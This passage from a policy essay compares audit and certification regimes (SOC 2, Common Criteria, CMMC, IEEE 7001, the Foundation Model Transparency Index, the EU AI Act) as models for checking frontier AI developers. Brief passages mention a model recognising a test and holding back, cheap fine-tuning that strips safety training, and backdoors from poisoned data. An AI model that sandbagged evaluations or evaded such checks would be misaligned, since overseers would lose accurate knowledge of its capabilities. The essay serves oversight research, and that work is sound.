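All of this assumes that the evidence is real and that the auditor looked at it. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, an anonymous whistleblower alleged in March 2026 that Delve, a start-up that sells software for automating compliance work, had generated identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls and passed the work to unaccredited firms overseas. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports a further allegation that the audit firms had rubber-stamped the reports. Several clients, including the AI coding company Lovable, announced that they were moving to competitors.

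Delve denies the allegations. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the two founders called them a coordinated smear campaign by a malicious actor, based on fabrications and material taken out of context. Delve attributed the similarity of the reports to standard templates. Templates could plausibly explain similar wording, since ATPI's report repeats the same tests under different criteria, but they would not explain identical evidence from different companies.

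Delve has also conceded some faults. According to UDLAP, a Mexican university that summarised TechCrunch's reporting, the company dropped substandard audit firms from its network and offered clients free re-audits, and its chief executive said it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. It has left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. None of this shows that Delve fabricated anything. The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. The institute can act against its members and refer unlicensed firms to state regulators.

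Whatever the truth about Delve, the business model puts auditors in a difficult position. The AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) warns that its members' increasingly common business arrangements with companies that sell SOC 2 software can threaten their independence. If a software company sends an auditor a hundred clients a year, an auditor who gives one of them a harsh opinion could lose the other ninety-nine. By 2023, according to Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments*, the AICPA was also concerned that auditors who relied too heavily on what the software supplied might fall short of professional standards. AI developers could run into the same problem if one company sold them the software for collecting evidence and also brought in the auditor.

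### Applying the method to an AI developer

Each step of a SOC 2 examination has a rough counterpart for a developer's published claims. The assertion in the table is the invented sentence about biological weapons from the first section.

| Step in SOC 2 | Counterpart for an AI developer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The law and the developer's frontier AI framework | The developer writes much of the content |
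| Scope | The models, versions and uses covered | Models used only inside the company may be left out |
| Description | The framework and the report on each model | The developer may not know why the model acts as it does |
| Assertion | "Tests found no serious help with biological weapons" | "Serious" needs a definition |
| Tests | Inspecting test records, or running the tests again | Results may not carry over to real use |
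| Opinion | The claims are accurate in all material respects | Nobody has agreed how large an error is material |

The method works best for checking the accuracy of claims, because an auditor can answer many of the questions involved from good records. For example, an auditor can check whether the developer defined "serious" before seeing the results, but only if somebody wrote the definition down at the time. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) makes a related argument about the FRONTIER Act, that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

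SOC 2 attestation also works for ordinary security at an AI developer. If the company closes a departing engineer's account, the engineer can no longer use it to copy the model. This control blocks one known route, though theft remains possible, and security staff have long experience of which routes attackers take.

There is no agreed list of controls known to make a model behave safely. A test for dangerous capabilities protects people only if it measures the right thing and someone acts on the result. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer carried out every procedure in its framework and still have little idea whether the model was safe. Inspectability is even harder to audit, because no known procedure reliably makes a model understandable. The auditor could verify that researchers had examined the model's internals before release, but not that they would have noticed a problem.

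Security auditors face a milder version of this. A company can pass every test and still suffer a breach, and A-LIGN's opinion includes the standard warning that people make mistakes and get around controls. The AICPA's criteria came from a committee and public comment, and no experiment showed that companies that meet them suffer fewer breaches. So AI auditing need not wait for proof that every control works. But security auditors regularly learn from break-ins which controls matter, and nobody wants to rely on catastrophic harm from AI for the same kind of evidence.

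Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of only validating those the company picked. This would shift audits from checking compliance towards assessing adequacy, and it would prevent a developer from passing by promising little. It would also make the result depend more on which auditor the developer hired. Partly for that reason, they want a standardised audit process. They also want rules to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and they propose AI Assurance Levels to show how far an audit relied on the company's word.

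## Security certification in levels: Common Criteria and CMMC

SOC 2 has no levels of strictness, so a travel company and a developer protecting the weights of a dangerous model would get the same kind of examination. Two other security regimes do have levels. Common Criteria certifies products such as operating systems and chips. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that work for the US Department of Defense, now using the name Department of War.

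### How Common Criteria works

Governments in North America and Europe created Common Criteria in the 1990s by merging their separate schemes for evaluating the security of computer products. It is now an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408. An evaluation begins with a security target, a document in which the vendor names the exact product and version, lists the threats it should withstand, states the assumptions about its operating environment, and describes its security functions. The evaluators check the product against this document.

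The vendor decides what goes into the security target, a weakness Gray also found in Facebook's assessments. A firewall maker could leave out the remote administration page, and the certificate would still be correct even if anyone could log in through that page. Protection profiles partly solve the problem. A profile is a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls or passport chips, which governments, buyers and vendors often write together. A vendor that claims to conform to a profile can't drop the requirements it dislikes. The US scheme now accepts evaluations only against profiles it has approved.

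The vendor hires an accredited private laboratory. A national body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, supervises the laboratory, reviews its report and issues the certificate. Unlike TRUSTe, the laboratory therefore does not decide whether to certify the company that pays it.

The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Each includes the work of the levels below it.

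| Level | Official name | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Evaluators test the product and search public sources for known weaknesses |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Vendor supplies design information and test results; evaluators repeat some tests and try simple attacks |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Vendor tests more thoroughly and shows how it protects its development process |
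| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Evaluators examine the detailed design and the source code, and try harder attacks |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Vendor describes the design in a more rigorous notation; evaluators act as moderately capable attackers |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Evaluators act as highly capable attackers |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Vendor proves mathematically that the design matches the specification |

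An EAL measures how thoroughly a product was evaluated, not how secure it is. Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4 in 2002, under a protection profile that assumed users were not hostile and attempts to breach security would be inadvertent or casual. Those assumptions were a poor fit for the internet. Microsoft continued to issue security patches for Windows 2000 for years afterward.

Serious flaws can go undetected at the higher levels too. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University found that Infineon chips generated encryption keys that attackers could feasibly break. Some of the affected products had been certified at EAL5 or above. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards that used the chips.

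The level is still useful for comparing products with the same security target, because the one with the higher level has passed a more thorough evaluation. If the targets differ, a buyer learns very little from comparing levels.

### The three levels of CMMC

CMMC examines contractors, and the level a contractor needs depends on the information it handles. The Department of War distinguishes two kinds. Federal contract information is unpublished material that a company receives or produces under a government contract, such as a delivery schedule. Controlled unclassified information is material that is not secret but that a law or government policy requires or permits agencies to restrict, such as technical drawings of a weapon part.

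- Level 1 is for companies with only federal contract information. They assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements.
- Level 2 is for companies with controlled unclassified information. It has 110 requirements in 14 families, as the Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards* explains. Under the original plan some companies would assess themselves, and others would need an accredited private assessor every three years.
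- Level 3 is for the information that the most capable attackers are likeliest to pursue. It adds 24 requirements, and the government's own assessors do the checking. A company needs a perfect Level 2 score before it can start.

A higher CMMC level therefore brings more requirements and, usually, a more independent examiner. Adding independent checks was a main purpose of the program. Contractors with controlled information already had to meet the 110 requirements, but the department mostly relied on their word that they did.

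The department has struggled to start the outside checks. It published a first rule in September 2020 with a five-year phase-in, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), and then redesigned the program. The new rule took effect in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2025). Phase 1, which relied mainly on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Phase 2 would have brought in the private assessors a year later.

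### How a score of 105 out of 110 can fail

At Level 2, a company starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it has not met. The *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in the eCFR, the online text of the regulation, bases each deduction on the damage the gap could do. A company loses five points for a gap that could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of the protected information, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect. A company that met only the requirement to have a security plan would score −203.

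A company with gaps can still get a conditional status and 180 days to close them. The main conditions, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, are that the company scores at least 80% of the maximum and that no open requirement is worth more than one point. The 80% threshold is 88 points, as Snodgrass (2025) notes in *CMMC Update*. The one exception to the one-point limit is for companies that encrypt the information with software the government has not validated. A few one-point requirements must also be met from the start.

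Take a company that meets every requirement except multi-factor authentication, which means asking users for a second proof of identity besides a password. If it has not introduced this for anyone, it loses five points:

110 − 5 = 105, or 95% of the maximum.

It fails, because the open requirement is worth more than one point. If it then introduces the second proof for administrators and remote users but not for other staff, the deduction falls to three points and it scores 107, but it still fails. A second company has 22 gaps, all in one-point requirements that may be met later. It scores 110 − 22 = 88, exactly 80%, and gets the conditional status.

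This ordering makes sense if a stolen password is enough to get into the first company's network. A transparency standard for AI could use the same method. A developer might publish excellent documents on a hundred subjects but refuse to show the examiner its test records, and that refusal would barely lower a simple average.

The numerical score depends partly on judgement. An assessor counts a requirement as met if the company's security plan describes a lasting exception to it, along with any measures that reduce the risk. Under self-assessment, the company decides whether its own exceptions are reasonable.

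### The return to self-assessment

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended Phase 2. Its *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) gives the cost to small businesses as the main reason. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also said there were too few assessors to do all the evaluations by November. The GAO, Congress's audit office, had found that the department had not assessed how it would deal with such a shortage. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* reports that agencies must now remove the requirements for private and government assessors from solicitations and existing contracts. Contractors still assess themselves, and the government examines a selection of them.

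Some of the cost attributed to certification had other causes. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes among the costs of the assessment, preparing evidence, and repairing weaknesses that companies should already have fixed. It adds that large contractors and government solicitations increasingly required Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work did not require controlled information, partly because of uncertainty about what might need to be shared later.

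The department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, according to DefenseScoop. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half supported the pause and that Davies wants a program that relies less on point-in-time assessments. The Cyber AB, which accredits the private assessors, replied that nothing can substitute for third-party verification and that self-assessment had failed. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the department gave similar reasons for creating CMMC.

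In late October the reform task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In a survey described in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, most respondents were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells CMMC assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors.

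Cost would be a weaker objection for frontier AI because the laws mostly target a few very large companies. The shortage of examiners could be worse, though. CMMC assessors work from a settled list of 110 requirements. Far fewer people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and the developers also want to hire them.

### What would set the level for an AI model

The government can usually tell how sensitive its data is before anyone examines the contractor, although SC Media notes complaints that agencies mark it inconsistently. For an AI model, the closest counterpart to data sensitivity is the harm its capabilities could make possible. Someone has to test a new model to learn what that harm is before anyone can decide how strict the examination should be.

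Training compute avoids this problem because developers can calculate it in advance. Both US state laws and the EU use it, but it is a rough proxy. A regulator could use compute to decide which models get a first round of tests, then use the results to set the level for the rest of the testing. Developers would have a reason to test weakly, since finding no dangerous capability would mean less scrutiny, so an outsider should probably run the first round.

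The level might also need to rise later, because a model can become more capable without any change to its weights as users find better prompts and connect it to new tools. A contractor's drawing of a submarine part, by contrast, seldom becomes more sensitive over time.

CMMC's approach applies more directly to a developer's own security, because model weights are sensitive data. A developer whose model could help someone build a weapon should have to protect the weights better than one whose model could not.

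The depth of examination is harder to borrow from Common Criteria. Up to about EAL3, evaluators do work that an examiner could also do for an AI model, such as testing it, repeating some of the developer's tests and checking how the developer controls changes. From EAL4 upwards, evaluators follow the security functions through the detailed design into the source code. The developer of a language model writes the training code, but the model's behaviour depends on weights that nobody wrote by hand, and no design document explains what each one does. The upper levels would therefore require a way to inspect how the weights produce the model's behaviour. Like EALs, the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are not safety ratings.

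### Whether a certificate survives an update

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product in the configuration the evaluators examined. Strictly, it stops applying when the vendor issues a patch or an administrator turns on a service that the evaluation left out. To avoid a new evaluation after every change, the vendor can submit an impact analysis that lists the changes and their effects on security. If the national certification body agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version. Major changes need another evaluation, although the evaluators can reuse some of the earlier work. Until that evaluation is finished, customers may have to choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a patched version without a certificate.

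CMMC allows more change because it covers an organisation. A Level 2 status lasts three years if the company affirms every year that it still complies. During that time the company can replace its laptops and hire staff, but a major redesign of its network requires a new assessment.

Impact analysis works for ordinary software because engineers can often tell from the changed lines which functions a patch might affect. Further training can change numbers throughout an AI model, and the amount of training is a poor guide to its effect. In 2023 Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, by training it on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. An impact analysis reporting "ten examples added" would have been accurate but would not have shown that the model had become less safe.

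Under the simplest rule, which would void the certificate at every update, a model that changes faster than examiners can evaluate it would never have a valid certificate, and developers would have a reason to delay safety fixes.

A better rule might require the examiner to repeat an agreed set of tests after each update, and the whole evaluation after a large rise in capability or a fixed period. Developers would learn to pass tests they knew, so the examiner would have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. The rule should also cover changes outside the weights, such as new safety filters, new tools or a different system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model).

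After an update, an examiner who certifies accuracy has to find out whether the developer reran its tests or copied the old results into the new report, while an examiner who certifies only disclosure has little extra work.

### Proving that the model served is the model examined

All of these rules depend on knowing when the model has changed. Anyone who has the file can easily check this with a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same string. The examiner can compute the hash of the weights it tested and print it on the certificate. Publishing the hash reveals no secrets, because nobody can work out the weights from it.

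People who download a model can then check their own copy, but customers who use a model over the internet can't, because they never see the file. Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that an auditor could correctly certify one model and a dishonest provider could then deploy a different one without users being able to tell.

Secure hardware could close much of this gap:

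1. When the server starts, a security chip records hashes of its basic software.
2. That software computes the hash of the weights as it loads them, and the chip records this too.
3. The customer's computer sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and the recorded hashes with a secret key.
4. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those on the certificate.

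The random number stops the provider from replaying an old answer. The customer also has to know that the model's replies come from the same machine. The chip can show this by signing the encryption key for the connection.

Aguirre and Millet describe a demonstration that used such chips to document training. Training a model twice on the same data can give different weights, so an auditor cannot check a developer's account of the training just by repeating the process. The Future of Life Institute (an AI policy group) and the start-up Mithril Security built a system that tied the hashes of the training code and data to the resulting weights. This could help an examiner check claims about which data went into a model. But the demonstration covered only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and nobody had yet tested how well the system would resist attack.

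Aguirre and Millet also write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. That goes too far, since they concede that the project does not address how to detect poisoned data. A signed hash can show that the developer trained on a particular file, but someone still has to examine the file and may miss a problem.

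Proof of the model's identity also has gaps. Filters and system prompts affect the answers, so the chip would have to record those as well. Developers often serve a compressed copy of a model to save money, and its hash will not match unless the examiner tested that copy. A provider could also answer the examiner from the approved server and send customers to another, so the customer's software has to check its own connections. Everyone has to trust the chip, even though the provider or its cloud company has physical access to it, and researchers have repeatedly used such access to extract secrets from secure hardware.

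Even if all of this worked, it would only rule out a swap. It would not detect a model that recognises a test and holds back, because the model's hash is the same during and after the test.

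## Scoring transparency: IEEE 7001 and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

CMMC assessors can score a contractor because the government has written down 110 requirements. An examiner certifying AI transparency would need a similar list, and two well-developed candidates exist. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, rates a system by what different people can find out about its behaviour. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, counts how many of 100 kinds of information a developer has disclosed.

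### Five groups of people and six levels

IEEE 7001 covers "autonomous systems" of all kinds, from care robots to chatbots, including those that use machine learning. Its general principle is that it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did, which is close to inspectability. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) helped write the draft standard and describe it in *IEEE P7001*. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behavior, and in a form the stakeholder can understand.

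The standard has separate levels for five groups, who need different things:

- Users need to know what the system is doing and why.
- The general public needs to know that it is dealing with a machine (level 1) and what data the machine collects (level 2).
- Safety certifiers need documents showing how the designers tested the system. Higher levels can call for a simulation of it or its source code.
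- Accident investigators need a record of what happened.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses also need evidence about the company, such as an ethical risk assessment (level 2) or complete audit trails (level 4).

Winfield and colleagues give short versions of the levels for two of the groups, worded for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
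| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log records sensor inputs, commands and actions, with dates and times |
| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if…?" | The log also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | No requirement | The designers also supply tools for visualising the log |

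At each level, the assessor decides only whether the system demonstrably has the required property. The users' levels aren't cumulative, but the investigators' levels are, so a system can't reach level 3 for investigators without meeting level 2.

The result is a profile with an entry for each group. Winfield and colleagues assess an imaginary talking teddy bear, which reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public and level 2 for the other three groups. Whether that is enough depends on a separate assessment of the harm the toy could do. The draft's minimum for compliance is very low. A system only has to reach level 1 for one group, so a chatbot could comply by having a user manual. Winfield and colleagues say that stating only that a system complies would be misleading, and they want people to see the whole profile.

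### Assessing a chatbot

Suppose a bank's customer-service chatbot, built on a large language model, wrongly tells a customer that she can repay her loan early without a fee. An assessor then rates how transparent the chatbot is to users and to accident investigators.

The bank has a written guide to what the chatbot does, so the chatbot meets level 1 for users. The guide has no interactive version, so the chatbot misses level 2. When the assessor asks the chatbot why it told the customer there was no fee, it replies that it relied on the bank's repayment policy. That looks like level 3. The chatbot also gives a sensible answer when asked what it would do if a customer reported a stolen card, which looks like level 4.

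In 2021 Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model seems to reach them with no extra work because it will answer almost any question, but its account of its own behaviour is also generated text and may be a plausible guess. The chatbot can therefore have the feature that level 3 requires without meeting the standard's definition of transparency, which demands honest information about causes. The assessor can check the level 4 answer by reporting a stolen card and watching what happens. Checking the level 3 answer takes an experiment, such as removing the repayment policy to see whether the chatbot still makes the mistake, and even that may not establish the cause.

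For investigators, the bank keeps a dated log of every message, every document the chatbot retrieved and every action it took. This log meets level 2 but misses level 3 because it is in the bank's own format. Even if saving the model's written reasoning satisfied level 4, the rating would stay at 2 because the levels are cumulative.

The chatbot's profile is thus 1, 3 and 4 for users and 2 for investigators. The evidence for investigators may well be more useful, despite its lower number. If the log shows that the chatbot retrieved an out-of-date policy, the bank has a good lead on what went wrong, whereas the chatbot's explanation could be wrong without anyone noticing.

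Winfield and colleagues anticipated much of this. They ask whether a system is transparent if people can inspect all its parts and still not understand the behaviour that emerges, and they warn that explanations can introduce errors and make people overconfident. They reply that an assessment is especially valuable when it exposes gaps in machine learning systems. This is a good answer when the test is strict enough to expose the gap, but a presence-or-absence test would hide it in the case of the bank's chatbot.

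The user levels also omit some things that matter to users. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) examines the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system, in which doctors can ask "why?" and "what if?" questions. The assessment does not cover whether the system shows how confident it is, or whether a doctor can ask why it chose one diagnosis over another.

### How the index arrives at a score

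*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, is the third and latest edition of the index. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and compute, 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 cover its use and what the company does after release.

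The team asked 23 companies to report on their main models. Seven (30%) did so, down from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team wrote reports for six others from public sources, with the help of an AI agent that found extra information on 8 to 17 indicators per company. The remaining ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, got no score. Scoring companies that decline to take part avoids some of the adverse selection that Edelman found among TRUSTe's members, but only for the companies the team chooses to cover.

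Two team members scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to respond, and many also argued their case by email and in meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and their scores rose by 9.71 points, while AI21 Labs' score rose by 19.

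| Who wrote the report | Scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The company | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 | 54 |
| The index team | Anthropic 46, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 25 |

The average overall score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest score in any edition. The 2025 scores are for models that companies had released by the middle of that year, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

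The fall from 58 to 41 does not reliably measure a drop in openness, because only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the set of companies changed too. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) stated that the indicators would change as the field did, which is reasonable for research but makes trends hard to read. The nine companies scored in both years provide better evidence. Seven of them scored lower, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. Some companies did publish less. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power.

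### What a point on the index shows

The index awards a point when a disclosure is specific enough to satisfy the indicator. IBM, for example, put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. An auditor could compare those figures with IBM's accounts. The index's method doesn't include that check, so a company could get the same point by inventing a precise figure.

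A developer can earn some points without disclosing the information requested. If it trains its model on rented computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it can get the point by saying so and naming the supplier that knows. This is fair to the developer, but it means that a developer can score 95 without publishing 95 facts.

The index also gives every indicator the same weight. Releasing a model's weights, which lets outsiders run their own experiments on it, earns one point, as does publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did. Five indicators cover risks, including whether the developer tested for them before release and which outsiders took part. A developer that disclosed everything except those five would score 95, the same as IBM, which earned all five.

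*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023), also published by the open-source research group EleutherAI, argues that the index's first edition left out part of what transparency means and measured how well a company documents a commercial product. Lambert defines transparency as "openness in good faith". Wan and colleagues treat openness, meaning public access to the weights, as separate from transparency. Their results support the distinction, since Writer scored 72 with a closed model and DeepSeek scored 32 with an open one. But DeepSeek's weights could be more useful than Writer's documents to someone trying to find out why a model acts as it does.

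### Gaming, or doing what the index is for

The companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could disclose information that outsiders didn't have. They may also have been more open already. On six indicators that depend on publicly visible information, such as a change log, they averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the others, a much smaller gap than in the total scores.

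In 2025 the team began giving companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator. Almost all of IBM's disclosures follow the format of these examples. This isn't dishonest, and IBM did publish facts that no other company did. But it shows that a company with enough staff can tailor its answers to the scoring guide, and a reader can't tell from the score how much of a rise came from better practice rather than better answers.

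Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on effort. They want the index to change companies' behaviour as well as measure it, and hope that companies will publish more to score better. They give the example of measures against the theft of model weights. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on the subject, whereas 8 of the 13 in the index now disclose something, in some cases because the index prompted them. The team has also tightened indicators that rewarded empty statements, such as one that gave a company a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation".

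These replies are convincing for a voluntary index. They would be weaker if a company needed a certain score to sell its model, because it would then have much more to gain from a disclosure that satisfied the scorer without being true or useful.

### Choosing the criteria for a compulsory certificate

Companies have a strong interest in which disclosures would be required. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) argues that industry's influence in standards bodies will probably favour transparency that demonstrates compliance over transparency that helps users. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) compares the index's original indicators with six government policies, including the EU's AI Act and the G7's code of conduct. Five of the six covered evaluations of intentional harm, such as misuse, but none required developers to make those evaluations reproducible by outsiders or to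 evaluate whether their safeguards worked.

The harder problem is that companies keep some information secret. US state laws apply to models above a compute threshold, but only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for their final training run. Google told the index team that such figures, combined with details of a model's design and data, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers. If Google is right, perhaps the figures should not be public, but an examiner bound to confidentiality could still check them. The index counts only public information, so it has no category for information shared only with an examiner.

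The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* presents IEEE 7001 as a complement to its CertifAIEd certification programme. The published criteria for the programme's transparency certificate (IEEE, 2022) are not themselves an IEEE standard. An assessor first judges how much harm the system could do, which determines how many requirements apply. The criteria list the evidence needed for each requirement, such as design specifications, system logs and interviews with employees. The assessor scores the evidence from 1 to 5, and the pass mark is usually 3.

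That comes closer to an audit than either IEEE 7001 or the index, but the requirements are still loose. One of them, mandatory even for low-risk systems, is to behave consistently and predictably in various environments. The document gives no measure of consistency, so a chatbot that words its answers differently each time could pass with one assessor and fail with another.

Both IEEE 7001 and the index would need substantial additions before a regulator could use them as criteria for a mandatory certificate. The index is the better starting point for certifying developers of frontier models, because its indicators are specific to such models. The regulator would need to replace the total score with a list of mandatory disclosures, starting with the risk evaluations. CMMC has a similar rule, under which a company with 105 points still fails if it has not met certain requirements. The examiner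 would have to check the disclosures against the developer's records, including confidential ones. The criteria would also have to apply to a named version of the model and stay fixed while the certificate is valid.

IEEE 7001's levels for accident investigators would be worth adding, at least up to level 3, because an auditor can't check a claim about an incident that nobody logged. The regulator should leave out the user levels that depend on a model's explanations of itself until examiners can reliably test whether those explanations are true.

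## The European Union's evaluation duties for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to test their most capable models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, but the EU does not issue certificates for these models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand a company's records and examine its models directly.

These duties apply to developers ("providers" in the Act) of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task and be built into many different products. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines systemic risk as risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale. It includes serious harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights.

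### Which models the duties cover

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if benchmarks or other suitable technical methods show that it has high-impact capabilities. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises whenever someone releases a more capable model.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the European Commission doesn't have to prove this for every model. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, even if its training took fewer operations. The Commission says its criteria include the model's test results, number of users and access to tools. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending an alert.

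A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can argue in that notice that its model is an exception. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds that the argument must concern what the model can do. For example, a company whose expensive training run went badly could show that the resulting model performs no better than much smaller ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply if the Commission finds the argument too weak.

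A provider that wants to challenge a designation must wait six months and present new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before trying again. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, though it can protect trade secrets.

### Compute against measured capability

A common approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is

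C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

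That is 3.6 times the EU threshold but about a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in US state laws. The developer could train on 2.7 times as much text and still stay below the US threshold.

The main advantage of compute is that the developer can do this calculation before training starts. This model would pass 10²⁵ operations about 28% of the way through its training, so a provider that had planned the run would have to notify the Commission long before it had a finished model to test. Capability tests can't give such early notice, and a provider that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to run weak tests.

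But the number of operations is a poor measure of what a model can do, and developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability as they learn to train more efficiently. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every year. Two years later, a rival could match the model above with 3.6 × 10²⁵ / 4 = 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. Both models would be equally useful to someone trying to build a weapon, but the presumption would apply only to the first.

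The Commission could try to designate the second model, but by then the frontier would probably have moved on, and the legal test for high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones. This relative test handles dangerous capabilities poorly, because a model that can help build a weapon can still do so after a better model appears, although defenders may have better tools by then. The designation criteria give the Commission some room to consider this, since they also cover impact.

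A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. The experts who led drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety and security expected the rules to apply to 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, they treated capability as the core of the definition and warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover the wrong models. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but the consolidated text of late July 2026 still had the original figure.

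Compute spent after training is another gap. A model can often solve harder problems if it has more time to reason, and that extra reasoning does not add to its training compute.

Using compute to trigger the duties and capability to correct the result still seems better than relying on either alone. The threshold should probably err on the low side, because missing a dangerous model is worse than including a weak one. The provider of a weak model has to do some paperwork and testing and can contest the classification, whereas the Commission may not learn that it missed a dangerous model unless someone outside the company tests it.

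### What providers must test and report

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider is responsible for this work, and the article does not name any specific tests.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out these duties in detail. The code is voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Signing gives limited legal protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that a code of practice does not create a presumption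 that the provider complies with the law.

A company that signs must define tiers of risk based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company plans safeguards for each tier and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability. The safeguards should therefore get stricter as capability rises, although compute usually determines whether the duties apply at all. The company still sets the tiers itself, a weakness similar to the one Gray found in Facebook's assessments, but it has to justify them to the AI Office.

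Before release, the company writes a model report. Take the invented claim from the first section, "Tests found no serious help with biological weapons". Under the code, the report to the AI Office would have to contain:

- all the relevant test results, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests
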